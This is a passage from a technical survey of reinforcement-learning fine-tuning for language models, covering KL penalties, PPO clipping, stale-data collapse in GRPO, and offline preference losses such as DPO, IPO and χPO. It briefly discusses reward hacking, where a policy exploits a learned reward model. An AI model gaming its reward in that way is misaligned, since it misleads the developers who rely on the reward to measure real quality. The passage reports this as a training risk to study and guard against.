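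The Kimi K1.5 and K2 models used a related method, policy mirror descent, which penalizes distance from a regularly updated reference. Xu, Lu and colleagues (2026) found that the practical loss also adds a second penalty, because it replaces a normalizing constant with the average reward. This second penalty restrains large changes in probability, especially when the average reward is low. Some of the method's stability may come from this penalty, which does not depend on the age of the reference.

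Other researchers drop the KL penalty. *One-Way Policy Optimization for Self-Evolving LLMs* (2026) notes that DAPO, a widely used variant of GRPO, removed it to avoid restraining the policy too much. *Demystifying Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) lists Dr. GRPO and GPG as other variants without it. *DeepTool* (2026) trained a tool-using model for up to 1,000 steps with $\beta = 0$.

Zhang and Ba, however, found that full fine-tuning collapsed without a small KL penalty. Liu and colleagues found that without one, the policy's outputs quickly lost their variety, which GRPO needs because it learns from contrasts between responses. A KL penalty of 0.0001 slowed this loss, as did looser clipping and an explicit bonus for varied outputs.

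Liu and colleagues suggest that dropping the penalty suits base models, which must change a lot, while a model that already reasons well has more existing ability that training could damage. The other results do not fit this division neatly. Zhang and Ba needed a penalty even though their main search runs started from a base model, and *DeepTool* did without one even though its model had already learned to reason through supervised fine-tuning. The runs also differed in task, length and limits on each update, any of which could determine whether a run succeeds without a penalty.

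### Which findings apply to learned preference rewards

A less noisy KL estimate should also be useful in online preference training, because the source of the reward does not affect how the averaged reference model lags behind the policy or the errors in the usual KL estimate. It is less certain that the gains would be as large as on multi-hop search, because those runs started from a base model that could barely do the task.

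The preference for token-level penalties is less likely to carry over. Zhang and Ba base it on long responses and reliable rewards. Chat responses are often shorter, so a whole-response penalty is less noisy. Controlling the policy's total departure from the reference model, including later departures that an early token makes likely, also matters more when the reward is imperfect.

Resetting the reference model carries the greatest risk. In its runs, NVIDIA reset the reference when KL divergence rose suddenly or validation scores fell, and could then use checked answers to see whether the model recovered. With a learned reward, the same signs may mean that the policy has begun to exploit the reward model, and a reset would make the exploiting policy the new reference. Developers could still use resets if they had fresh human judgments to confirm that the policy had improved, much as the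 reward condition protected the refreshed teachers in self-distillation.

Models can still behave badly when rewards are checkable. In Liu and colleagues' third run, responses suddenly grew longer because the model repeated its answers and did not stop, so they had to add a penalty for responses that failed to end properly. DeepSeek was much more cautious with learned rewards. It used rewards from preference models only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in the second stage of R1's training because, according to *DeepSeek-R1*, longer training on them may lead to reward hacking.

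## Removing ratio clipping from PPO in RLHF

PPO's ratio clipping limits how far the policy moves while it trains on one batch of responses, whereas the reference model restrains it over the whole training run. In RLHF, the policy often moves only a little on each batch. Ahmadian and colleagues removed clipping from PPO without hurting performance, but their runs made only two updates per batch. Training on older responses is much harder, and clipping does not always prevent it from failing.

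### The surrogate objective and the four cases of clipping

PPO has to improve the current policy $\pi_\theta$ using responses that the sampling model $\pi_{\text{old}}$ wrote. If the whole response counts as one action, reweighting the samples makes this exact:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[A(x,y)\big] = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{old}}}\left[\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y\mid x)}\,A(x,y)\right]$$

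PPO for language models uses a token-level surrogate objective, which sums $\rho_t A_t$ over the tokens of each response. Here $A_t$ is the advantage estimate for token $t$, and $\rho_t$ is the token's probability under the model being trained divided by its probability under the model that generated the response. When the two models are identical, the gradient of the surrogate is the ordinary policy gradient.

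The surrogate becomes less reliable as the trained model diverges from the sampling model, partly because $\rho_t$ corrects for the changed probability of token $t$ but not for that of the tokens before it. Suppose training has raised the probability of each of 200 tokens by 1%. The full response is now 7.3 times as likely as under the sampling model, yet PPO gives each token a weight of only 1.01. Multiplying the ratios would remove this bias, but a few responses with very large weights would then dominate the average.

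The advantages are also estimated from a limited sample. If a token had probability 0.01 and an estimated advantage of 1, raising its probability to 1 would multiply its contribution to the surrogate by 100, even if the estimate came from a single response.

Trust region policy optimization (TRPO), PPO's predecessor, deals with this by limiting the KL divergence between successive policies, which requires expensive second-order calculations. PPO instead takes the smaller of $\rho A$ and its clipped version. With $\epsilon = 0.2$, there are four cases in which the ratio lies outside the range from 0.8 to 1.2:

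| Advantage | Ratio | $\rho A$ | Clipped version | PPO uses | Effect on the token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | 1.3 | 1.3 | 1.2 | 1.2 | No gradient |
| +1 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.7 | Gradient raises its probability |
| −1 | 1.3 | −1.3 | −1.2 | −1.3 | Gradient lowers its probability |
| −1 | 0.7 | −0.7 | −0.8 | −0.8 | No gradient |

Clipping removes a token's gradient only when the token's probability has already moved far in the direction its advantage favours. If updates to other tokens have pushed the probability the wrong way, the gradient remains and can bring it back. For a token with a negative advantage, this gradient grows with the ratio without limit, so at a ratio of 5 the token has five times the weight it had before the first update on the batch.

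Clipping only approximates a trust region. After clipping removes a token's gradient, the token's probability can still change, because all tokens share the same weights and the optimizer carries momentum from earlier updates. Clipping also doesn't limit the first update on a new batch. The current policy and the sampling model are still the same then, so every ratio is 1 and the gradient is $A\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta$, the same as without clipping.

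A run that makes one update per batch trains identically with and without clipping, apart from small numerical differences between the software that generates responses and the software that trains on them. Clipping can take effect only from the second update on a batch. If PPO splits a batch into $N$ mini-batches and uses each once, the last update trains on responses that are $N-1$ updates old. Responses also get older with extra passes over the batch and with asynchronous training, in which the sampling model generates new responses while the policy trains on earlier ones.

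### Clipping in simulated robot control

*Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients* (Engstrom, Ilyas et al., 2020) tested how much clipping contributes in PPO's original setting, with agents that learned to control simulated walking robots. Training made ten passes over every batch, so clipping could take effect often. The paper compared standard PPO with a version without clipping and a version that kept clipping but dropped details found mainly in PPO's code, such as reward scaling and a decaying learning rate.

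| Task | Standard PPO | No clipping | Clipping, no code-level details | Learning rate, standard PPO | Learning rate, no clipping |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker2d | 3292 | 2867 | 2735 | 0.0004 | 0.00007 |
| Hopper | 2513 | 2371 | 2142 | 0.0003 | 0.00006 |
| Humanoid | 806 | 831 | 674 | 0.00015 | 0.00002 |

Removing the clip lowered the reward by 13% on Walker2d. On the other two tasks, the 95% confidence intervals overlap. This comparison somewhat favours the version without clipping, because Engstrom and colleagues searched for its best combination of code-level details, while standard PPO used a fixed one. Dropping the code-level details lowered the reward by 15% to 17% on every task.

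The search selected policy learning rates 5 to 7.5 times lower for the agents without clipping. These agents could do without clipping partly because smaller steps, like clipping, kept the policy near the sampling model.

Engstrom and colleagues also found that the largest probability ratios in a batch consistently exceeded PPO's nominal limit of $1+\epsilon$, even with clipping on. The average KL divergence between successive policies still stayed small, probably in large part because of the size of the steps.

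### The two jobs of the old policy

In ordinary PPO, the sampling model both corrects for the source of the data and serves as the point from which clipping measures movement. Hilton, Cobbe and Schulman (2021), in *Batch size-invariance for policy optimization*, separated these two jobs. The correction must use the model that generated the data, but any recent policy can serve as the starting point for the clip. They call this second model the proximal policy, $\pi_{\text{prox}}$, and maximize

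$$\frac{\pi_{\text{prox}}}{\pi_{\text{old}}}\,\min\big(\rho' A,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho',\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,A\big), \qquad \rho' = \frac{\pi_\theta}{\pi_{\text{prox}}}$$

Suppose a stale sampling model gave a token with a positive advantage a probability of 0.10. The policy at the start of the current round gave it 0.15, and the current policy gives it 0.16. Ordinary PPO computes a ratio of 1.6 and discards the gradient, although the token's probability has risen only 7% in this round. The separated version computes $\rho' = 1.07$, keeps the gradient and gives it the correct weight of 1.6.

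Hilton and colleagues tested using separate policies to compute the importance weights and to limit how far each update can move the model. They trained on 16 video games, holding back the data for a fixed number of sampling rounds before using them. When the most recent policy was used for both, the incorrect weights made training highly unstable after even a short delay. When the policy that sampled the data was used for both, short delays slowed learning unnecessarily, though the stricter limit helped with very old data. With separate policies, performance barely fell until the data were about eight rounds old, or more than 500,000 game steps.

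That test used the recent policy as $\pi_{\text{prox}}$. In PPO-EWMA, Hilton and colleagues replaced it with an EMA of the policy's weights, updated after every gradient step. In ordinary PPO, the size of each sampling batch determines how old the reference policy for clipping becomes, so changing the batch size also changes how fast the policy can move. With an EMA, developers can set that age directly. For example, if they reduce the batch size by a factor of four, they raise a mean lag of 9 steps to 36 so that the average covers the same amount of data, and they halve Adam's step size.

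With these adjustments, a related algorithm performed almost as well with one copy of each game as with 256. The final normalized scores at the largest and smallest batch sizes differed by 0.052, or by 0.019 without one outlying game. The step-size adjustment mattered most, and adjusting the average made only a small difference at each batch size. These experiments support controlling the age of the clip's starting point, but they provide little evidence that averaging weights improves the policy. Unlike an averaged reference model in RLHF, the average never appears in the reward or in a penalty for leaving the starting model.

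### Removing the clip and then the ratio

Ahmadian and colleagues tested this in RLHF by training 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia models on summarization and dialogue, and a 7-billion-parameter Llama model on dialogue. They first turned off clipping in PPO for both the policy and the value network. Then they also removed the ratio and set $\lambda = 1$, which leaves the simplest token-level policy gradient. Neither step harmed learning, and removing the clip improved it slightly. In the runs with clipping, less than 5% of the loss per batch reached the clipping limit on average, across all combinations of model and dataset.

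These runs took two gradient steps on each batch, with a learning rate of 0.000001. Clipping could not take effect on the first step, so if the 5% average includes both steps, the clipping rate on the second may have been as high as 10%. Removing the ratio also has little effect when the policy has changed so slightly. For example, if a token's ratio is 1.05 on the second step, removing it makes the token's gradient about 5% smaller.

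The published comparison of PPO with and without clipping shows reward curves for the Llama model on dialogue. The run without clipping also turned off clipping for the value network, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of clipping the policy ratio, and the two changes could have had opposite effects that cancelled out. The curves plot the same reward the policy was trained on, so they can't be used to detect overoptimization. They are still more direct evidence than the two-point advantage of clipping in the dual-penalty PPO experiments, where other settings also changed.

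Ahmadian and colleagues also compared PPO with REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO). RLOO samples several responses to each prompt and subtracts the average reward of the others from each response's reward, so it needs no value network. With four responses per prompt, RLOO won 77.9% of comparisons on summarization, 10 points more than PPO. On dialogue, it won 43.7% with Pythia and 64.1% with Llama, leading PPO by 15 and 32 points. These leads are little evidence about clipping, because RLOO also changes the advantage estimate and the number of responses. DPO beat PPO by 30 points on dialogue with Llama, which is another sign that this PPO baseline was weak.

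### Why so few tokens reached the limit

Ahmadian and colleagues argue that large, destructive updates are rare in RLHF because the starting model already concentrates its probability on a few sensible continuations. After the first position in their Llama model's outputs, the most likely token usually had about 60% of the probability, and the top 16 together had more than 90%. They take the low share of clipped loss as a sign that training was close to on-policy.

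This concentration may also make the share of clipped loss misleadingly low. A token with a probability above 0.83 can never reach a ratio of 1.2, because its probability cannot exceed 1. It can reach the lower limit of 0.8, but only after a large change. Lowering a probability from 0.9 to 0.72 takes a drop of 1.25 in the token's logit, while lowering one from 0.01 to 0.008 takes a drop of only 0.23. Since most tokens in a response are highly predictable, few will reach either limit even if the policy has changed considerably at positions where several tokens were plausible.

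The strong starting model only partly explains why clipping was unnecessary. The policy also stayed close to the sampling model because training took only a few small steps before each new round of sampling. Clipping may still be needed when training starts from an equally good model but reuses each batch many times.

### Reused and delayed responses with learned rewards

Tajwar, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data*, distinguished between two ways of making PPO's data older. In one experiment, PPO generated larger batches and used each response once, in mini-batches of 64. A learned reward model favoured short responses. PPO learned faster with one or two mini-batches per sampling round than with three or four. When the starting model already often produced responses of the best length, batch size hardly mattered.

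In the other experiment, PPO made up to eight passes over the same responses, and eight passes worked about as well as one. By the eighth pass, the responses were at least seven updates old, whereas in the slowest run with large batches they were at most three updates old. The harm therefore doesn't depend only on how many updates old the responses are.

According to Tajwar and colleagues, PPO tolerates repeated passes over the same responses because its off-policy correction stops responses that are too old from contributing to the gradient. Clipping could produce this result, because later passes have little effect on tokens that earlier passes have already moved to the clipping limit. A method that imitated the best of several responses without such a correction improved with a second pass but got worse with many. Tajwar and colleagues also found PPO more robust to reuse than REINFORCE,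 but the two methods differ in more than clipping.

Noukhovitch, Huang and colleagues (2024) varied the age of the data over a much wider range in *Asynchronous RLHF*. They trained a 410-million-parameter Pythia model to summarize Reddit posts and used a larger reward model to judge the summaries. Each run made 256 updates, with between 1 and 64 per sampling round, so at 64 the policy generated new responses only four times. PPO performed about equally well with one and two updates per round, then steadily worse as the number increased.

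Old data mostly slowed PPO down. At a given distance from the starting model, the win rate was about the same at every setting, but runs with older data did not move as far from it. Clipping may have contributed to the slowdown, since it removes more of the gradient as the ratios spread out. But all these PPO runs used clipping, so they cannot show whether PPO would have done better or worse without it.

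An experiment with RLOO comes closer to answering that question. Plain RLOO, which has no ratio to the sampling model, fell to zero performance with 16 updates per sampling round. When Noukhovitch and colleagues added the ratio and PPO's clip, RLOO still learned. In their main comparison, however, this clipped version lost much of its quality as the data aged, and so did PPO.

This is the clearest evidence that what Ahmadian and colleagues removed can become necessary. But the ratio and the clip were added together, so either could have made the difference. The ratio was also computed over the whole response, which makes the clip much stricter than PPO's per-token clip. If each of 100 tokens becomes 0.2% more likely, each token's ratio is 1.002, far below a clipping limit of 1.2, but the ratio for the response is 1.22, which exceeds it.

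Online DPO was the most robust to stale data. It was the only method that learned reasonably well with 64 updates per sampling round, and it was more robust with larger policies. It uses neither clipping nor a ratio to the sampling model, so a method can be robust to stale data without them. Noukhovitch and colleagues suggest that online DPO is robust because its loss compares two responses to the same prompt. Training the model to imitate the better of two responses was not as robust.

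Training on responses generated one step earlier did almost no harm. When Noukhovitch and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model this way with PPO, it won 52.6% of comparisons with human-written answers, compared with 53.0% for ordinary PPO, and training took 12% less time. Online DPO scored 57.2% with or without the delay.

### Very old data and collapse despite clipping

Asynchronous training is more attractive for long reasoning problems because synchronous training can't finish a batch until its slowest response is complete. Most experiments with very old data therefore use checkable rewards and GRPO, which keeps PPO's clip but has no value network.

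Song, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Collapse in Asynchronous GRPO*, trained Llama models with 1 and 3 billion parameters on mathematics, with clipping on throughout. They copied the policy to the sampling model every $S$ updates and varied both $S$ and the learning rate. Both models gave the same pattern:

| Learning rate | $S = 8$ | $S = 16$ | $S = 32$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.000001 | Collapse at 32 updates | Collapse at 32 | Collapse at 32 |
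| 0.0000005 | Collapse at 64 | Collapse at 64 | Collapse at 64 |
| 0.0000002 | Stable | Collapse at 160 | Collapse at 160 |
| 0.0000001 | Stable | Stable | Collapse at 320 |

Runs were stable when $S$ times the learning rate was at most 0.0000016, and collapsed when it was 0.0000032 or more. Later runs with $S = 32$ stayed stable for about 1,400 updates at a product of 0.00000256, which narrowed the gap. Developers who double the interval between copies should therefore roughly halve the learning rate. Song and colleagues explain this by bounding the error that old data add to the gradient. The error returns to zero with each new copy. Adam keeps each step roughly proportional to the learning rate, so $k$ updates after a copy, the error is at most a constant times $k$ times the learning rate.

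This bound does not explain why training collapses, because a small error need not build up. They also model the error as reinforcing the policy's recent movement and keeping the same direction after each copy. Under these assumptions, the weights drift at a steady speed until they leave the region where the surrogate is reliable. This would explain why the time to collapse depended on the learning rate but not on $S$. The times in the table match the rule exactly, but a collapse can show up in the sampling model's reward only when a new copy is made, and most settings were run only once.

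The 3-billion-parameter runs that collapsed often improved at first. In the most gradual case, the reward fell only after 320 updates. A lower learning rate can therefore postpone a collapse without preventing it, and an unstable setting may look safe in a short test. Song and colleagues found a similar pattern with an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, which took twice as long to collapse at each unstable learning rate.

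Clipping did not prevent any of these collapses, but removing it may be no better. *How Off-Policy Can GRPO Be?* (2026) summarizes the findings behind M2PO, a method for training on stale data. Standard clipping discarded too much of the gradient when the data were old, while training without a trust region improved at first and then collapsed. M2PO instead limits the average squared ratio across a batch and masks only the tokens that contribute most to it. Ahmadian and colleagues saw a slight boost without clipping, which would be compatible with this early improvement, although their data were much fresher.

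*BAPO* (2025) also reports that as its data get older, GRPO clips more tokens, the policy's entropy falls faster, and training becomes less stable. If most of the clipped tokens are rare ones with good outcomes, clipping could speed up the fall in entropy, because it stops the policy from making those tokens more likely.

The part of the objective that clipping does not limit can also cause problems. *How Off-Policy Can GRPO Be?* attributes training failures on heavily reused batches to drift in the later tokens of responses with negative advantages, and stabilizes training by filtering them out. *Stabilizing Off-policy LLM Optimization with Prefix Importance Ratio* (2026) addresses the missing correction for earlier tokens. Its method beat M2PO by an average of 1.4 points in the paper's more off-policy test.

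Another option is to lower the learning rate when the data become unreliable. *Stable Asynchrony* (Huang, Zhang et al., 2026) detects this from the effective sample size, which falls when a few responses dominate the weighted average. For example, if nine responses have a weight of 0.5 and one has a weight of 5, the effective sample size of the ten is only about three. Scaling the learning rate with the effective sample size and using a baseline that reduces noise kept training stable on data 128 steps old. Like the unclipped agents in robot control, this method relies on smaller steps to limit the damage from unreliable gradients.

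### The age at which results change

The table shows the number of updates made on each round of sampled responses. It excludes repeated passes over the same responses, which PPO tolerated better.

| Training | Reward | Little or no harm | Harm appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO without clip or ratio, Ahmadian and colleagues | Learned | 2 updates | Not tested |
| PPO with clipping, Tajwar and colleagues | Learned | 2 updates | 3 updates, slower learning |
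| PPO with clipping, Noukhovitch and colleagues | Learned | 2 updates | Gradual decline after 2 |
| RLOO without clip or ratio, Noukhovitch and colleagues | Learned | 1 update | No useful learning by 16 |
| GRPO with clipping, learning rate 0.0000002, Song and colleagues | Checkable | 8 updates | Collapse at 16 |
| GRPO with clipping, learning rate 0.0000001, Song and colleagues | Checkable | 16 updates | Collapse at 32 |

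With learned rewards, performance starts to suffer after about two updates, and the RLHF test without clipping went no further than that. By 16 updates, removing both the clip and the ratio seriously hurts performance, at least for RLOO. We don't know where between 2 and 16 updates PPO begins to need its clip, because none of these experiments removed only the clip while varying the age of the data.

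Developers cannot apply the limits found for GRPO directly to PPO. The PPO runs of Noukhovitch and colleagues did well with a starting learning rate of 0.000003 and two updates per round. The product of these is 0.000006, nearly twice the value at which GRPO collapsed. The models, rewards and batch sizes all differed, so developers have to find the limit for their own set-up. Dropping the clip is a reasonable simplification for runs with one or two small updates per batch, but for runs with older data it is safer to start by keeping the clip and reducing the learning rate.

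## Clipping and other limits on change in offline preference losses

PPO's clipping limits how far the policy can move before new responses are sampled, but offline training never samples new responses. If the responses in the dataset came from the reference model, the same limit would apply to the policy's total change over the run rather than to its change in each round. If they came from other models or from people, developers often have no record of the original probabilities, so they can't compute the ratio that PPO clips.

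In offline training, a trust region can still mean the set of policies whose responses resemble those that annotators judged. Offline losses enforce this region only loosely, because they compute their limits on the labelled responses, and the policy may still drift toward unlabelled ones.

### Why PPO's range does not suit whole responses

If the reference model wrote the responses, DPO's log-ratios are the logarithms of the ratios PPO would clip. PPO's usual range of 0.8 to 1.2 allows log-ratios between −0.22 and 0.18. A log-ratio of −40 for a rejected response is far outside that range, but over 200 tokens it averages −0.2 per token, a ratio of 0.82, which is within PPO's range. To keep the whole response's log-ratio above −0.22, training could lower each token's probability by only 0.1% on average.

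Clipping on whole responses would stop training on a pair once the chosen response had become 20% more likely and the rejected one 20% less likely. With $\beta = 0.1$, the margin between their implicit rewards would then be 0.04, which implies a 51% probability for the annotator's choice. Nearly every pair would therefore stop contributing to the gradient before the policy had learned much from it.

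### A minimum that favours an unseen response

Xu and colleagues, who tested an averaged reference model in their PPO ablation, also constructed an example with three possible responses. Its dataset contains one pair, in which annotators preferred $y_1$ to $y_2$.

| Model | $y_1$ (chosen) | $y_2$ (rejected) | $y_3$ (not in the data) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| One policy that minimizes the DPO loss | 0.1 | 0 | 0.9 |
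| PPO's solution | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Let $a$ and $b$ be the policy's probabilities for $y_1$ and $y_2$. The reference model's probabilities are equal and cancel, so the DPO loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = \log\left(1 + \left(\frac{b}{a}\right)^{\beta}\right)$$

The loss approaches its minimum of zero as $b$ approaches zero, for any positive $a$. The policy can therefore minimize the loss while giving 90% of its probability to $y_3$. PPO cannot reach this policy, because its solution multiplies the reference model's probabilities, so a response with zero probability under the reference model keeps zero probability. Xu and colleagues prove that the policies PPO can find, using a reward model fitted to the same data, are a proper subset of those that minimize the DPO loss.

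The example shows what the loss permits, but training does not necessarily produce it. If each response had its own adjustable logit, DPO's gradient would raise the logit of $y_1$, lower that of $y_2$ by the same amount and leave that of $y_3$ unchanged, so $y_3$ would not gain probability. The drift depends on responses sharing parameters, as they do in a neural network. In a test with eight prompts and eight possible responses, Xu and colleagues trained small networks with DPO, and the probability of one response outside the data rose from 0.11 to 0.23. The recurrent network in TR-DPO's toy example shifted probability in a similar way.

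PPO's protection is also weaker in practice than in the table, because a language model gives almost every response a nonzero probability. If the reference model gave $y_3$ a probability of 0.001 and the reward model scored it 0.84 above $y_1$, PPO with $\beta = 0.1$ would still end with about 90% on $y_3$.

Clipping the DPO loss would not rule out the bad policy, because the loss depends only on $a/b$. Suppose training stopped on this pair once $a/b$ reached 1.5, the value implied by PPO's two limits. The probabilities could then be 0.6, 0.4 and 0, or they could be 0.06, 0.04 and 0.90.

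Limiting each response separately would help in this example because $y_1$ and $y_2$ hold all the reference model's probability, but two labelled responses in real text hold almost none. With log-probabilities of −60 and −55, as in the worked DPO example, they account for about $10^{-24}$ of the total, so keeping both fixed would leave nearly all the probability free to move. PPO's KL penalty can detect the drift because PPO samples from the policy. Nine out of ten samples from the bad policy would be $y_3$, and the penalty would apply to each one.

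### Limits on the margin

DPO's sigmoid slows training on a pair but never stops it on clean labels, and $\beta$ strongly affects how far apart the log-ratios of the chosen and rejected responses can move. The pair's weight falls to 0.05 at a margin of 3, which corresponds to a difference of 30 between the two log-ratios when $\beta = 0.1$ and 600 when $\beta = 0.005$.

IPO does have a stopping point, its target of $\frac{1}{2\beta}$ for the difference between the log-ratios, which is 5 at $\beta = 0.1$. Beyond this target the gradient reverses and brings the pair back, which a clip would not do. (*Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling* writes the loss so that the target is $\frac{1}{\beta}$, so the same $\beta$ allows twice the margin.)

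Even so, IPO limits how strongly the policy separates the two responses, but it does not limit how far the policy moves from the reference model. In the three-response example, probabilities of 0.0993, 0.0007 and 0.9 meet the target exactly. The target also did not prevent overoptimization in the offline IPO runs of Tang and colleagues.

The importance-sampling paper offers an explanation. Let $h$ be the difference between the log-ratios. In the paper's form, the IPO loss for one pair expands to

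$$(\beta h - 1)^2 = 1 - 2\beta h + \beta^2 h^2$$

The middle term widens the margin, and the last term is the regularizer. If both responses come from the current policy, the average gradient of $h^2$ points in the same direction as the gradient of the KL penalty. If they come from the reference model, this holds only near the start of training. As the policy moves away from the reference model, the last term increasingly lowers the probabilities of both responses, which shifts probability to text outside the dataset. In a calculation with four possible responses, the two gradients nearly agreed when $\beta$ was large but could point in partly opposite directions when it was small. The same analysis applies approximately to DPO near the starting point.

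### Capped importance weights

*Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling* tries to correct this without generating new responses. It multiplies each pair's loss by

$$w = \min\left(\frac{\pi_\theta(y_c\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_c\mid x)}\cdot\frac{\pi_\theta(y_r\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_r\mid x)},\ \epsilon\right)$$

where $\epsilon$ is a cap. (The paper prints a maximum in place of the minimum, but its text describes a cap.) The weight is large for pairs the current policy is likely to write and small for pairs it has moved away from. Without the cap, the weighted average would match online training on average, provided the reference model wrote the data and could produce everything the policy can.

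These weights distinguish cases that DPO treats the same. In the worked DPO example, one policy had log-ratios of 2 for the chosen response and −8 for the rejected one, while another had −2 and −12. DPO gives both a weight of 0.27. The importance weight multiplies this by $e^{-6}$, or 0.0025, in the first case and by $e^{-14}$, or less than one millionth, in the second. A pair has almost no effect on training once both its responses become unlikely.

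The restraint comes from these small weights. The cap is meant to keep a few pairs with very large weights from dominating the gradient. In the ablation, raising the cap to about 2.7 let the policy move furthest from the reference model, as measured by KL divergence, and gave the highest win rate, around 92%.

In effect, the weights stop training early. On summarization with a 3-billion-parameter Llama model and $\beta = 0.01$, the weighted version of DPO settled at a KL divergence of about 30, while most of the other methods peaked after 30 to 40% of the data and then got worse. At $\beta = 0.1$, however, the weighted version moved further than the others and performed better, so the weights do more than add a stronger penalty. The same reward model labelled the pairs and scored the results, which makes overoptimization easy to measure but makes the results weaker evidence about human preferences.

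On Anthropic's dialogue data, GPT-4 preferred the weighted version's responses over the dataset's chosen ones 74.0% of the time, compared with 71.1% for DPO. This gap is several times the variation across three seeds. The gain on AlpacaEval 2, from 5.8% to 6.3%, amounts to about four of its 805 prompts.

The weights do not repair drift that has already happened. In the three-response example, the pair's weight falls to zero as $b$ does, and the loss then has no gradient to bring probability back from $y_3$. The gradient computation must treat the weight as a constant. Otherwise, training could reduce the loss just by making both responses unlikely.

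### The chi-squared penalty in χPO

Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, changed the penalty itself. The KL penalty grows with the logarithm of the ratio $z = \pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}}$, so a large increase in a response's probability costs little. The chi-squared penalty grows with the ratio itself. Their method, χPO, combines the two by replacing $\log z$ in the DPO loss with

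$$\phi(z) = z + \log z$$

χPO also clips the difference between the two implicit rewards to the range from $-2R$ to $2R$, where $R$ is the largest possible reward. Real rewards lie between 0 and $R$, so the clip removes a pair's gradient only once the implied difference exceeds twice the largest possible real one.

The exact solution of χPO makes no response more than $1 + R/\beta$ times as likely as under the reference model, up to a constant factor. With the KL penalty alone, the limit is about $e^{R/\beta}$. For $R = 1$ and $\beta = 0.1$, the limits are about 11 for χPO and 22,000 for the KL penalty alone.

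The new term also changes how much weight each response gets in training. DPO gives equal weight to raising the chosen response's log-probability and lowering the rejected one's. χPO multiplies the first weight by $1 + z_c$ and the second by $1 + z_r$, so as $z_c$ rises above $z_r$, raising the chosen response gets more weight. This counteracts DPO's tendency to lower both log-probabilities. If both responses have become much less likely than under the reference model, $z_c$ and $z_r$ are close to zero and the update is almost the same as DPO's.

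A variant of an example from Huang and colleagues shows how χPO can help when the data are incomplete. The reference model gives a safe response a probability of 0.5 and two rare responses 0.05 each. The safe response has a reward of 0.5, one rare response has a reward of 1, and all other responses, including the second rare one, have a reward of 0. The dataset contains neither rare response, so the fitted reward model may give the high score to the wrong one. With this mistaken reward and $\beta = 0.1$, DPO's exact solution gives the zero-reward rare response a probability of 94%, so the solution's true average reward is 0.03. χPO gives that response 26% and the safe one 72%, for a true average reward of 0.36. The reference model's average is 0.30.

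Raising $\beta$ to 0.5 would lift DPO to about 0.34, so with this little data χPO's main advantage is that it tolerates a poor choice of $\beta$. Huang and colleagues show that the gap between the two methods at their best settings matters more as the dataset grows, because DPO then improves far more slowly. They also considered adding a supervised loss on the chosen responses to DPO. This would rule out the bad policy in Xu and colleagues' example, because it directly rewards giving probability to $y_1$, but it fails in Huang and colleagues' example.

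### What χPO's guarantee requires

Huang and colleagues prove that with $n$ preference pairs and a suitable $\beta$, χPO's shortfall in reward against any comparison policy $\pi^*$ is at most proportional to $\sqrt{C/n}$, where $C$ is the average of $\pi^*/\pi_{\text{ref}}$ over responses drawn from $\pi^*$. If $\pi^*$ always gives the same response and the reference model assigns it probability 0.5, then $C = 2$. If that probability is 0.001, then $C = 1{,}000$, and the same bound requires 500 times as many pairs.

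χPO can therefore compete with any policy that the data cover well. DPO's comparable bound depends on the worst-covered policy that the model could represent, even if a well-covered policy would be good enough. *SquareχPO* (2025), which extends the method to private and corrupted labels, attributes the difference to the added linear term in $\phi$, which makes the method pessimistic about responses with little data.

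The guarantee depends on several assumptions:

- The reference model wrote the responses in the dataset, and the labels follow the Bradley-Terry model. Public datasets with responses from other models violate the first condition.
- The network can represent the exact solution of the penalized problem.
- The differences between implicit rewards are bounded for all possible responses, including those that nobody labelled.
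- The best choice of $\beta$ depends on $C$, which developers do not know. A choice made without it gives a weaker bound, proportional to $C/\sqrt{n}$.

Much of the protection against drift comes from the third assumption. Suppose the reference model gives $y_3$ a probability of 0.001 and the policy gives it 0.9. At $\beta = 0.1$, DPO's implicit reward for $y_3$ is 0.68, which looks reasonable, while χPO's is 91. A model restricted to reasonable rewards therefore could not drift this way under χPO. But an ordinary language model has no such restriction, and χPO's clip cannot enforce the assumption for $y_3$ because it applies only to labelled pairs.

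The bound also contains a factor of $e^{2R}$. If rewards range from 0 to 5, that factor is about 22,000, so the theorem is more useful for comparing methods than for predicting how much data a run needs. When preferences are circular, Huang and colleagues prove that no offline algorithm can have a guarantee that depends only on how well the data cover the best policy.

### χPO's experiments

Huang and colleagues trained a one-billion-parameter Pythia model on Reddit summaries and used GPT-4o as the judge. The table shows win rates averaged over three seeds, with standard errors.

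| $\beta$ | Epochs | χPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5 ± 1.3% | 55.8 ± 2.1% |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1 ± 0.6% | 50.3 ± 0.8% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0 ± 1.6% | 38.0 ± 0.7% |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6 ± 1.6% | 14.7 ± 3.9% |
| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8 ± 2.3% | 3.4 ± 1.5% |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6 ± 0.8% | 0.5 ± 0.2% |

The two methods were practically tied at the usual setting of one epoch with $\beta = 0.05$, but χPO was much better when training ran longer or the penalty was weaker. A bad setting therefore harms χPO much less. However, the same $\beta$ restrains χPO more, and its policies stayed closer to the reference model, so the comparison does not show that χPO would be better at the same distance from that model. χPO still lost 8 points between the second and fourth epochs at $\beta = 0.05$, so it slows overoptimization without eliminating it.

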